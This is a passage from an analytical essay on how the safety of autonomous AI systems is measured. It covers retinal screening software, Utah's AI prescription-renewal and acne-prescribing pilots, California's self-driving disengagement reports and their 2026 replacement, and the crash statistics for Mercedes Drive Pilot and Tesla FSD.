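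The company accepted liability for the system's performance and carries malpractice insurance. It had little choice, because a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph is unlikely to buy a tool that makes them liable for its reading. The company's decision shows that a maker can take on the legal risk of an autonomous diagnosis and still sell the product, though one example doesn't establish how liability affects the rest of the market.

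Digital Diagnostics also had good evidence about the software it was insuring. Its trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and expert readers graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes. The software detected 173 of the 198 participants with more than mild disease (87%) and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the 621 without it (90%).

Clinical use alone would not have produced the first of those figures. Researchers could count misses in the trial only because someone checked the patients the software had cleared. In ordinary use, a patient who is wrongly cleared goes home, and the error surfaces at the next screening a year later, if the patient comes back, or when their sight begins to fail. By then it is hard to tell a missed case from a new one.

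The stakes are serious because the disease can blind people, but it usually develops slowly, and annual screening gives a second chance to catch it. The authorisation also excluded harder cases, so the 87% does not apply to them. These were people who already had symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, people who had been treated for retinal disease, and pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress quickly.

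### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for companies that agree to a supervised trial. In January 2026, Doctronic started using AI to renew prescriptions under such an agreement. The agreement covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Doctronic also excluded all injectable drugs for safety, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring.

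According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review the decisions after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy. After that, they check only a sample.

In the first five months of Doctronic's Utah pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They wanted more information on the other 9%, so a second physician reviewed those cases. At least one physician approved 97% of renewals.

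The 97% figure is generous because only renewals that the first physician had questioned got a second opinion. That opinion favored the renewal about two times in three, which raised the figure from 91%. Nobody sought a second opinion on the renewals that the first physician had accepted, though a stricter colleague might have questioned some of them, so the process could raise the figure but not lower it.

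All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to draw out a new symptom, the physician wouldn't know about it either and would have no reason to disagree. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, which would catch at least some of these omissions.

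Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension in April. The state refused on the grounds that a licensed physician was still reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That review is good reason to think patients were safe at the time, but it also limits what the pilot's early results can show. The state reported no serious incidents in the first three months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*), which is weak evidence about what will happen once physicians no longer review every decision. The same update mentions that outside testers had found ways an ill-intentioned user might exploit the system, although the state thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

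### Acne, and what 500 patients can show

The next pilot goes further because the AI chooses a new treatment. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 5 October) that Utah had approved Nolla Health's acne service. Adults photograph their faces and answer questions, and the AI picks from a list of preapproved treatments. The service covers only creams and other topical drugs and does not treat severe acne.

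According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews each one afterwards, until the pilot reaches 500 patients. From there a physician checks a tenth of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written permission. (Accounts differ on some details. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, which would make 600 in all.)

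Suppose none of the first 500 patients suffers serious harm. By the rule of three, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%. But two physicians will have approved the first 100 prescriptions in advance. Only the other 400 patients will have used the AI on its own, so the bound for them is 0.75%.

The test is less demanding than even these bounds suggest. Serious harm from an acne cream is very rare whoever prescribes it. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a group of 500 patients would have no serious harm 95% of the time. If the AI made the rate ten times higher, the group would still have none 61% of the time. Requiring no serious adverse events would stop a disastrous system, but it does little to distinguish a good one from a fairly bad one.

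Agreement with physicians is more informative, because disagreements are common enough to count. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports Nolla's claim that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of the first 100 pilot cases, the true agreement rate is probably between about 89% and 98%. The pilot reviews every prescription up to the 500th, so it should also record far more of its failures than hospitals did with the sepsis model.

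Nolla chose acne because it is "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence". That is a sensible place to start, and the company gives patient safety rather than lawsuits as the reason. Nolla still faces legal risk, because its contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids it to disclaim liability in its terms of service for harm that the AI's output causes. But the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello considers Doctronic's contract murky on who is responsible for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

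It is also unsettled whether Nolla's service is a medical device under federal law. Software that analyses photographs and deals directly with patients looks much more like a device than like exempt decision support. The law professor Sara Gerke asked ASCO AI in Oncology whether the service is a device and, if so, whether the FDA had permitted it, since a state can waive only its own rules. If it is a device, Nolla would have to report serious injuries to the FDA as well as to Utah.

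The company is already looking beyond creams for adults. Its chief medical adviser told KSL that it is exploring birth control, hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. Hormonal contraceptives, unlike acne creams, can cause blood clots, and choosing one safely depends on facts that a photograph of a face doesn't show, such as whether the patient smokes or has migraines. Severe acne is often treated with isotretinoin, an oral drug that causes serious birth defects. The pilot will include no patients on either drug, so 500 or even 5,000 acne cases without harm would leave the upper bound on the rate of harm from each at 100%.

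## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

Under rules dating from 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year. They reported how many miles their test cars had driven themselves and how often the safety driver, a trained person behind the wheel, had taken over. The DMV called a takeover a disengagement. By contrast, when a doctor corrects an AI's recommendation before it reaches the patient, often nobody counts the correction.

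The term "disengagement" was loosely defined. The Robot Report, a trade publication, defines it as a detected failure of the technology or a safety driver taking immediate control, and notes that each company decided for itself what qualified. The DMV has described its rule in two ways. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which announced the last reports, refers to drivers taking control because of "a technology failure or other concern". California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains why the state later dropped the reports, describes a duty to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine ones. Switching to manual control to park at the depot would count under the second description but probably not under the first.

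Companies had to report disengagements to hold a testing permit. The original rules also required certified test drivers and $5 million of insurance, according to Autoblog (2014). A company first tested with a safety driver in every car, could then apply to test without one, and finally applied for a deployment permit, which allowed commercial use.

### What the reports left out

Companies reported only their tests on California's public roads, not those on private tracks, in simulation or in other states, where some did much of their work. Claims Journal (2018) reported that Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, almost halved its California test miles in 2017 while expanding in Texas, Washington and Arizona.

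The disengagement reports also left out all driving under deployment permits. Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles in California between 2014 and 2023, when it won approval to charge for driverless rides, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). The reports did not cover its paid driverless trips after that. So as a company's best system moved into commercial service, it dropped out of the data, and the reports increasingly covered systems the company was still developing.

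The statewide totals fit this pattern. Companies reported about 9.07 million test miles for 2023, including 3.27 million with no driver in the car. For 2024, California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives 4.5 million miles, of which 0.55 million were driverless. Driverless test miles fell by 83% and miles with a safety driver by 32%. The DMV doesn't give a cause, but Waymo's move to deployment and the state's suspension of its rival Cruise in October 2023 would both have reduced test miles.

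A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have made companies report disengagements in deployment too, but the DMV never required this.

The last large exclusion was driver assistance. The engineering society SAE International grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and California's reports covered only Level 3 and above. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the car monitors the road and alerts the driver to take over when necessary. From Level 4, it can drive without a human driver, at least within its operational design domain.

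Tesla was almost absent from the reports because its Full Self-Driving software, which customers use on California roads every day, counts as driver assistance. Reuters found that Tesla had logged no autonomous test miles in the state in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, and only 562 miles since 2016. In July 2025 it started what it called a robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area, but human drivers operate the cars with the software's help. If one of them grabs the wheel to avoid a cyclist, Tesla doesn't have to report it, whereas a Waymo test driver who did the same would have added to Waymo's disengagement count.

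By February 2026 Tesla held only California's entry-level permit and had not applied for another, though its chief executive, Elon Musk, has often blamed the state's approval process for the lack of driverless Teslas there. Tesla also told the DMV that parts of the agency's planned crash and failure reporting were "overly burdensome". Claims Journal describes a "shadow mode" in which customers' cars try out autonomous technology and generate data for the company. Tesla may therefore know a good deal about how its software fails, even though the public has data from only 562 miles of driving.

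### Same software, different number

A company's disengagement rate also depended on where it drove. Suppose a system needs a takeover every 10,000 miles on freeways and every 1,000 miles on city streets. A company that drives 90% of its test miles on freeways will report a disengagement about every 5,300 miles. If it drives 90% of them in the city instead, it will report one about every 1,100 miles with the same software.

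How readily the safety driver takes over matters as much. Suppose two companies' cars each do something worrying 100 times in 100,000 miles, and five of those incidents would end in a crash if nobody stepped in. One company tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, so they take over all 100 times, or once every 1,000 miles. The other tells its drivers to wait until they are sure, and they take over 20 times, or once every 5,000 miles. The second company looks five times better, although its drivers are more likely to react too late to prevent one of the five crashes. Rewarding companies for a low count of takeovers encourages them to have their drivers wait.

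Both effects were present in California. The website Robohub notes that city streets with pedestrians are much harder to drive on than highways, that companies typically tell safety drivers to disengage if they have any doubt, and that what counts as doubt varies between drivers and companies. Google also replayed its disengagements in a simulator. A company that left out takeovers that looked unnecessary in simulation would have reported fewer disengagements.

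For 2017, Mercedes-Benz reported 824 disengagements, "manual or automatic", in about 1,088 miles, or one every 1.3 miles. Waymo's figure that year was one every 5,600 miles. Mercedes's test cars were probably less capable, but driving ability alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 4,000 times.

According to The Robot Report, Waymo also said of its 2018 results that it looked for places that would challenge its cars, and that disengagements there were "actually a good thing" because they exposed problems it could fix. This is a reasonable way to test a car, but it makes the published disengagement figure worse.

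### The last reports and Nuro's fall

The last disengagement reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog published figures for three of them in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
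| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Nuro, previous year | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |

By this measure Zoox was three times as good as Waymo, but the table leaves out the driving done by Waymo's driverless taxi fleet. Waymo was the only company with permission to run a large fleet of this kind in California. Its 174 disengagements came from its remaining test work, which may have involved newer software or harder streets.

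Nuro's miles per disengagement fell by more than two thirds in a year. The drop is too large to be due to chance, since Nuro had 244 disengagements in 2025 and would have had about 77 over the same miles at its earlier rate.

Consumer Watchdog treats the fall as a sign that the technology is unproven, and Nuro's software may have become worse. But Nuro may also have given its cars a harder job. It was preparing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid that they hoped to launch in San Francisco in 2026. A new vehicle on crowded streets could need more takeovers even if the software had improved. Something similar seems to have happened at Waymo in 2021, when its disengagement rate nearly quadrupled and it blamed a new vehicle, according to a Verge article copied at techyes.pages.dev. Nuro's drivers may also have become more cautious, or Nuro may have started counting takeovers it used to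 leave out.

Driving fewer easy miles would not fully explain the change. Nuro drove 53,000 fewer miles than the year before but recorded 141 more disengagements, so something else must have increased their number.

Nuro's longer history also suggests that miles per disengagement is a poor measure of progress. In 2019 the company reported a disengagement every 2,022 miles, according to another copied Verge article at thevergetoday.pages.dev. Its 2024 figure was almost identical. The work probably became harder as the cars improved, though it is also possible that five years of engineering made no difference.

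Nuro could separate these explanations by breaking down its miles and disengagements by road type, vehicle and software version. If disengagements per mile rose on the same streets, in the same vehicle, after a software update, the software is the likely cause. If they stayed level on each type of road while more of the driving moved downtown, the change in routes explains the overall rise, and reweighting the figures to a fixed mix of roads would remove it. To check whether its drivers had become more cautious, Nuro could replay both years' takeovers in one simulator and count how many would have ended in a collision if the driver hadn't stepped in. If simulated collisions per mile held steady while takeovers per mile tripled, the drivers had probably become quicker to step in.

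The reports give the location and conditions of each disengagement but don't break down the miles driven in the same way, so outsiders can't calculate a disengagement rate for city streets or for rain.

### How people used the figures

The DMV warned in its announcements that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". People compared the companies anyway, partly because they had little other evidence. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States, but noted that the companies questioned the data's value.

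Companies questioned the disengagement statistic less when the numbers were good. Brad Templeton, in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), calls disengagements a "messy" statistic and mentions that Waymo's blog post reported an improvement from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement.

Journalists used the reports to rank companies. WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* ranked BMW second based on one disengagement in 638 miles. With only one event, the true rate could be anything from one every 115 miles to one every 25,000. Researchers have also pooled the companies' reports. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (2025) combines 39,000 disengagements over 14 million miles from 2019 to 2022, or one every 359 miles. The companies differ so much that this average may not describe any of them.

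Nuro averaged 646 miles between disengagements. Consumer Watchdog treats that average as a limit when it claims in its headline that Nuro "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention. If disengagements came at random at that rate, a Nuro car would go 700 miles without one about a third of the time. The group also quotes RAND's finding that proving safety takes hundreds of millions of miles. By that standard, Nuro's record is too short, and so are Zoox's and Waymo's test records.

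Lin and colleagues use California's reports as an example of a general error, in which people treat data that a regulator collected for monitoring as if someone had designed it for comparing systems. They describe four mismatches between such data and claims about safety:

1. **Construct.** The event that companies record is not the ability that people want to judge. A takeover reflects the driver's nerves as well as the car's skill.
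2. **Exposure.** A count of events means little without it. California did collect miles, so its reports were better in this respect than a bare list of incidents.
3. **Domain.** A result applies to the roads, weather and traffic in which the company tested, and each company chose its own.
4. **Capture and governance.** Somebody decides which events to log, how to classify them and who may see the details. In California the companies did most of this themselves.

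The last mismatch is the hardest to remove, because the company with the fullest data also has the most to gain from a good result. Lin and colleagues would still include companies in evaluation, since nobody else has the necessary logs, but they ask for open methods and, where possible, independent replication. Their paper makes an argument and doesn't estimate how much each mismatch distorts a comparison.

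### The rules of April 2026

The state abolished disengagement reports in new rules adopted on 28 April 2026, which the California DMV summarises in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV explained that the old data "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because so many takeovers were routine or precautionary. It accepted this argument from the industry, which had collectively opposed expanding disengagement reporting. The companies had an obvious interest in getting rid of an embarrassing number, but they were right that it combined dangerous failures with routine takeovers, such as those for lunch breaks.

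Companies must now report four other things. A system failure is a malfunction that stops the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving, and it counts when a human takes over because of it. An immobilisation is a driverless car getting stuck until someone intervenes. Hard braking means losing at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The fourth is mileage. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the duties for testing. The companion rules for deployment, which the California DMV (2025) had first put out for comment a year earlier, extend some of them to commercial service:

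| What companies report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Yes | No | Level 3 only |
| Immobilisations | No | Yes | Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Miles driven | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most valuable change, in the last row, requires companies to report their miles in commercial service every quarter. The disengagement reports lacked this mileage for the most advanced systems. Combined with the crash reports that companies already file with the federal government, it should let the DMV calculate crash rates for deployed cars. The immobilisation reports also cover deployment, and they record whether a stuck car was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on railway tracks.

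The rules deal less well with the safety driver's judgement. Companies have less reason to discourage caution, because precautionary takeovers no longer count, and they must report a system failure regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened. But each company now has to decide whether a takeover was a response to a malfunction. Suppose every sensor is working, but the car mispredicts a cyclist's path and the driver brakes. The company could call this degraded performance of the driving task, which it must report, or a sensible precaution, which it doesn't have to report. Under the old rule, it would probably have reported the takeover either way. The reports could therefore omit some of the most informative failures, in which a system in working order makes a bad decision.

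Hard braking leaves less room for interpretation because the car's instruments measure it. The DMV set the threshold to avoid counting harmless stops, and it limited the reports to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. That limit excludes many city streets where pedestrians cross. A car that fails to brake also doesn't trigger a hard-braking report, though it may well cause a crash that must be reported.

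Other gaps remain. Companies report miles for each test vehicle but don't separate freeways from city streets, so their choice of routes can still change a rate. The regular reports exclude testing on private roads and in other states. The rules still start at Level 3, so Tesla's driver assistance remains exempt, although the DMV may now use demonstrations and media reports to decide whether a car belongs in a higher category. Because the measures changed, nobody can check whether Nuro's 646 miles improved in 2026.

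### Permits, caution and liability

Many of California's test cars drove on busy city streets, where a mistake can kill, but the safety driver lowered the stakes. State permits determined when a company could operate without one. The new rules require 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy a car. Those 100,000 miles are enough to expose a very bad system, but they are only about 6% of the 1.6 million crash-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated are needed to show that a car matches the human crash rate.

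Permits also limit how a company can operate after deployment. It needs the DMV's approval before it expands to a new type of road or a new area, changes its operating hours, or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. These limits determine which failures can be observed.

Engineering caution accounted for much of the rest. Companies told their drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt. Musk told analysts in October 2025 that Tesla could probably "just let it loose" in more cities but didn't want to take the chance. He gave safety as the reason, though he may also have been thinking of lawsuits.

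The evidence that liability confined the testing is weaker. Every company had to carry insurance wherever it tested, so the requirement gave no particular reason to choose easy streets. Consumer Watchdog predicts that Uber could get away with deploying Nuro's technology only under a ballot measure Uber has proposed, which the group opposes and says would limit injured people's access to lawyers. But Waymo deployed its driverless taxis in California without any such protection.

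Heavy trucks are the clearest case. California banned self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from its public roads until April 2026, so twelve years of disengagement reports contain no evidence about them. Even a company willing to accept full liability for crashes could not have tested one there.

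## Who pays for a crash: Mercedes Drive Pilot and Tesla Full Self-Driving

Mercedes-Benz and Tesla have both sold software that drives a private owner's car. Mercedes promised to take responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot caused, and let owners switch it on only in slow motorway traffic. Tesla leaves the driver responsible and lets people use Full Self-Driving (FSD) almost anywhere. On the SAE scale, Drive Pilot is Level 3 and FSD is Level 2.

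### Where Drive Pilot worked

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow Level 3 systems. In December 2021 the German vehicle authority approved Drive Pilot under UN Regulation 157, the international technical rules for such systems. Mercedes-Benz (2021) announced that it was the first carmaker to meet them. The driver could read or watch a video while the system was on. Mercedes's promise didn't replace German law, and Mercedes-Benz explains that the driver is still among those who can be liable under that law. For example, a driver who ignored a request to take over could be at fault.

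The conditions for using the system come from Mercedes-Benz, the Mercedes-Benz owner's manual and the California DMV:

- The car had to be on a suitable motorway. Germany approved 13,191 km of them, and California's permit excluded city and county streets.
- The speed limit for the system was 60 km/h (37 mph) in Germany and 40 mph in California.
- The system needed a suitable vehicle in front to follow, and at first it worked only in heavy traffic.
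- California allowed it only in daylight, and not in heavy rain, heavy fog or construction zones.
- The road needed lane markings, the sensors had to be clean, and a camera had to be able to see the driver's eyes.

Mercedes later relaxed some of these limits. Germany approved a version for speeds up to 95 km/h (59 mph), according to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024). It was an option on the S-Class and EQS luxury models, starting at €5,950. The company's American arm, MBUSA (2025), says a 2025 US software update extended the system to some construction zones.

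Public figures for the number of cars with Drive Pilot, the miles they drove with it on, and their crashes are hard to find, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. Even a perfect record would probably have been too short to show that the system crashes less often than human drivers. If 1,000 owners each drove 1,000 miles a year with the system on and never crashed, then by the rule of three the crash rate after one year could still be as high as 3 per million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles for American drivers. The original version's miles would also have been driven at low speeds. A car moving at 95 km/h has two and a half times the energy of one moving at 60, so that record would be weak evidence of how badly the faster version might hurt someone.

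Dnistran reported in January 2026, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, that Mercedes had "temporarily scrapped" Drive Pilot in the United States. According to WardsAuto, the new S-Class has a driver-assistance system instead, while Mercedes develops a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and tests a driverless taxi in Abu Dhabi. California's reporting rules came in April 2026, three months after Dnistran's report, which was too late to reveal much about Drive Pilot.

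### What Tesla counts as a crash

Tesla has published crash statistics since October 2018, and by February 2026 its customers had driven 8.2 billion miles with FSD. *Article 39*, a dossier Tesla prepared for European approval, defines a major collision as one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, and a minor collision as one in which none deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

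Some serious crashes could meet neither definition. If a 2,000 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 40 mph and carries the person along, the car slows by only about 2.5 km/h, so the pedestrian may die without the crash counting as even a minor collision.

The quarterly reports originally covered Autopilot, Tesla's older, simpler system intended for highways. Highway driving produces fewer crashes per mile than city driving. Tesla reported its best quarterly figure, one crash per 7.63 million miles, in early 2024, according to EVMagz. The company compared such figures with a US average of about one crash per 700,000 miles, and in July 2025 its finance chief said that a car on FSD was ten times safer.

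In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives the first results as 715 major collisions, or one per 5.11 million miles, against a US average of one per 699,000, a ratio of about seven. In 2026 Electrek reported newer figures of 5.3 million and 660,000 miles, a ratio of eight. More than half of the increase came from the lower US average rather than from fewer crashes per mile with FSD.

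### From eight times safer to two

The US average is a poor match for Tesla's count. Tesla calculates it by dividing all the miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Many of these crashes don't set off an airbag, and the US count includes vehicles that were only dented. A Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026) found that the same federal data also identify airbag crashes. When a University of Michigan researcher used those instead, Tesla's earlier tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. A similar correction would reduce today's eightfold advantage to between twofold and threefold.

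Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions. On its website, the company defends the tow-away figures as the federal data closest in severity to its major collisions, because about 72% of crashes in the main police-report database involve only property damage. It also acknowledges that the comparison may be skewed in either direction.

The average Tesla is also newer than the average American vehicle (4.1 years old versus 12.8), and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment. That equipment may make a large difference. In Tesla's own data, when humans are driving, Teslas that lack features such as automatic emergency braking, mostly early models, have 2.3 times as many major collisions per mile as Teslas that have them.

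Tesla says the fairest comparison is between its own cars with and without FSD, and this does remove several problems. The dossier breaks down the North American figures for January to October 2025 by road type. The manual cars here all have modern safety features:

| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
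|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Arterial (main through road) | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Urban collector (busy local road) | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Overall, the manual cars crash about 2.5 times as often. But FSD drives more on highways, which are the safest roads for both groups. If the manual cars had driven FSD's mix of roads, their rate would have been

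0.63 × 0.21 + 0.11 × 0.46 + 0.22 × 0.76 + 0.04 × 1.00 = 0.39

which is about twice FSD's rate. So the advantage falls from eightfold to twofold without any change in how the software drives.

Even the twofold gap may be partly due to when people use FSD. Tesla can't adjust its fleet figures for weather, darkness, traffic or the difficulty of the manoeuvres, so the dossier includes a warning about "potential selection effects". Suppose a tenth of manual miles were ten times as dangerous as the rest, and drivers always switched FSD off for them. The manual crash rate would then be 1.9 times FSD's even if people and FSD drove equally well. This case is extreme, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Newer cars may explain some of the rest, since every car in the FSD group has a recent onboard computer and the manual group seems to include older cars.

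Early European results also favour FSD. According to Tesla figures reported by EVWire, there were no highway collisions in 26 million miles on FSD from April to July 2026, and 88 in 267 million miles of manual driving. At the manual rate, there would have been eight or nine collisions in the FSD miles, so luck is an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that a driver with FSD crashes less on the highway trips where people choose to use it.

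### The driver in the record

All of these figures describe a human and a computer together. Tesla argues in its dossier that FSD should not be judged only on its manoeuvres, because the driver's ability to take over is part of the design. That is a reasonable way to assess a supervised system. But Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of driving data to achieve safe unsupervised driving. Although supervised miles can help train the software, they are much weaker evidence that it no longer needs a supervisor.

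Suppose FSD would cause a major collision every 50,000 miles if left alone, and drivers prevent 99% of them. The published rate would be one per 5 million miles. If FSD would instead cause one every 500,000 miles and drivers prevented 90%, the published rate would be the same, even though the second system is ten times as reliable without a driver's help.

Tesla's dossier contains some data on interventions by trained drivers, on set routes in six European cities that Tesla chose to be difficult. A test counted as failed if the driver had to step in to keep the car safe or legal. FSD failed 846 of 34,024 tests at traffic lights (one in 40) and 191 of 2,707 at stop signs (one in 14). It failed 2,267 tests in all over roughly 14,000 miles, or about one every six miles. There were probably fewer takeovers than that, since one takeover could count as a failure in several overlapping tests. Tesla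 also reports no safety-critical events, and none of these failures would appear in a table of collisions.

Tesla has much fuller evidence internally. Former employees told Reuters about clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise pedestrians on crossings. Reuters didn't see the clips. The former employees also described two large screens in a Utah office that displayed the miles between interventions. One former employee said the figure went "up and down like the stock market". The public has no such figures because California's disengagement reports excluded driver assistance.

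A takeover can also change where a crash is counted. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes control ten seconds before impact, Tesla's five-second rule excludes the crash from FSD's total and presumably adds it to the manual total. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report a crash if the system was on within the 30 seconds before it. Misclassified crashes affect FSD's rate more than the manual rate because Tesla counted only 382 major collisions with FSD, compared with 12,668 in manual driving. Moving 38 crashes from manual to FSD would raise FSD's rate by 10% and lower the manual rate by 0.3%.

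### Investigations and verdicts

NHTSA had four active investigations into Autopilot and FSD in May 2026. In one, the agency is examining whether Tesla's 2023 recall of Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. Another concerns poor visibility, such as fog or sun glare. NHTSA closed the preliminary stage of that investigation in March, after recording nine crashes in a population of 2.4 million cars (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026), and was still examining the problem in May. A third covers running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic. It began in October 2025 with 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injuries among 2.88 million cars, according to a Xinhua report on Sina Auto (2026).

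These counts can prompt a recall, but they don't give a failure rate. In a June letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators complained that NHTSA doesn't collect the miles driven. They also wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes, and that it may receive no data from a crash violent enough to destroy the car's communications. That autumn, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a fatal crash with details still withheld, and in November *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported more from federal filings. The filings establish that a system was on, but they don't establish that it caused the crash.

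Tesla's position that the driver is responsible doesn't bind a jury. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Ifeng, 2026).

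Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least cap the punitive damages at about $129 million, three times the compensation. Tesla has settled several similar cases on undisclosed terms, so the cost of leaving the driver responsible is also partly hidden.

### How much of the contrast is liability?

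Responsibility for crashes seems to affect what carmakers sell. Fortune (2021) reported that executives worried about product liability at Level 3, where responsibility for the driving passes to the car, and preferred to keep improving driver assistance. A carmaker that expects to pay for each crash has a reason to limit the system to easy conditions, which keeps the record small. If it expects the driver to pay, it can allow far more miles, but the results then also reflect the driver's corrections.

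Tesla's taxi service in Austin fits this pattern. No owner supervises those cars, and Tesla has been much more careful with them. A year after the June 2025 launch, it had only about 50 cars, in a limited area that former employees say staff had mapped in detail. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000, even though the cars started out with human monitors on board. Fortune compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for human drivers, but the taxi count can include scrapes too gentle to meet Tesla's definition. The comparison with private FSD cars doesn't isolate the effect of liability, because removing the attentive owner also makes an injury more likely, and a company that cared only about safety would start small too.

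The two makers differ in other ways. Drive Pilot combined several kinds of sensor with detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras and a neural network that it says can cope with unfamiliar roads. Mercedes sold Drive Pilot as an expensive option on two models, while Tesla offers FSD across its range. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the end of Drive Pilot to cost, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. BMW is also dropping its Level 3 system, and its head of development told journalists that demand was too weak to make the technology profitable (S&P Global, 2026). Mercedes's plan for a faster version also suggests that liability alone didn't deter the company.

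Regulation probably accounts for much of the difference. UN Regulation 157 originally capped Level 3 systems at 60 km/h regardless of who paid for crashes, and California set its own limits in the permit. Level 2 systems in the US need no such permit. Drivers are responsible for supervising FSD in both the US and Europe, and the same party pays for a crash, but European rules kept customers from using it until regulators began approving it in April 2026.

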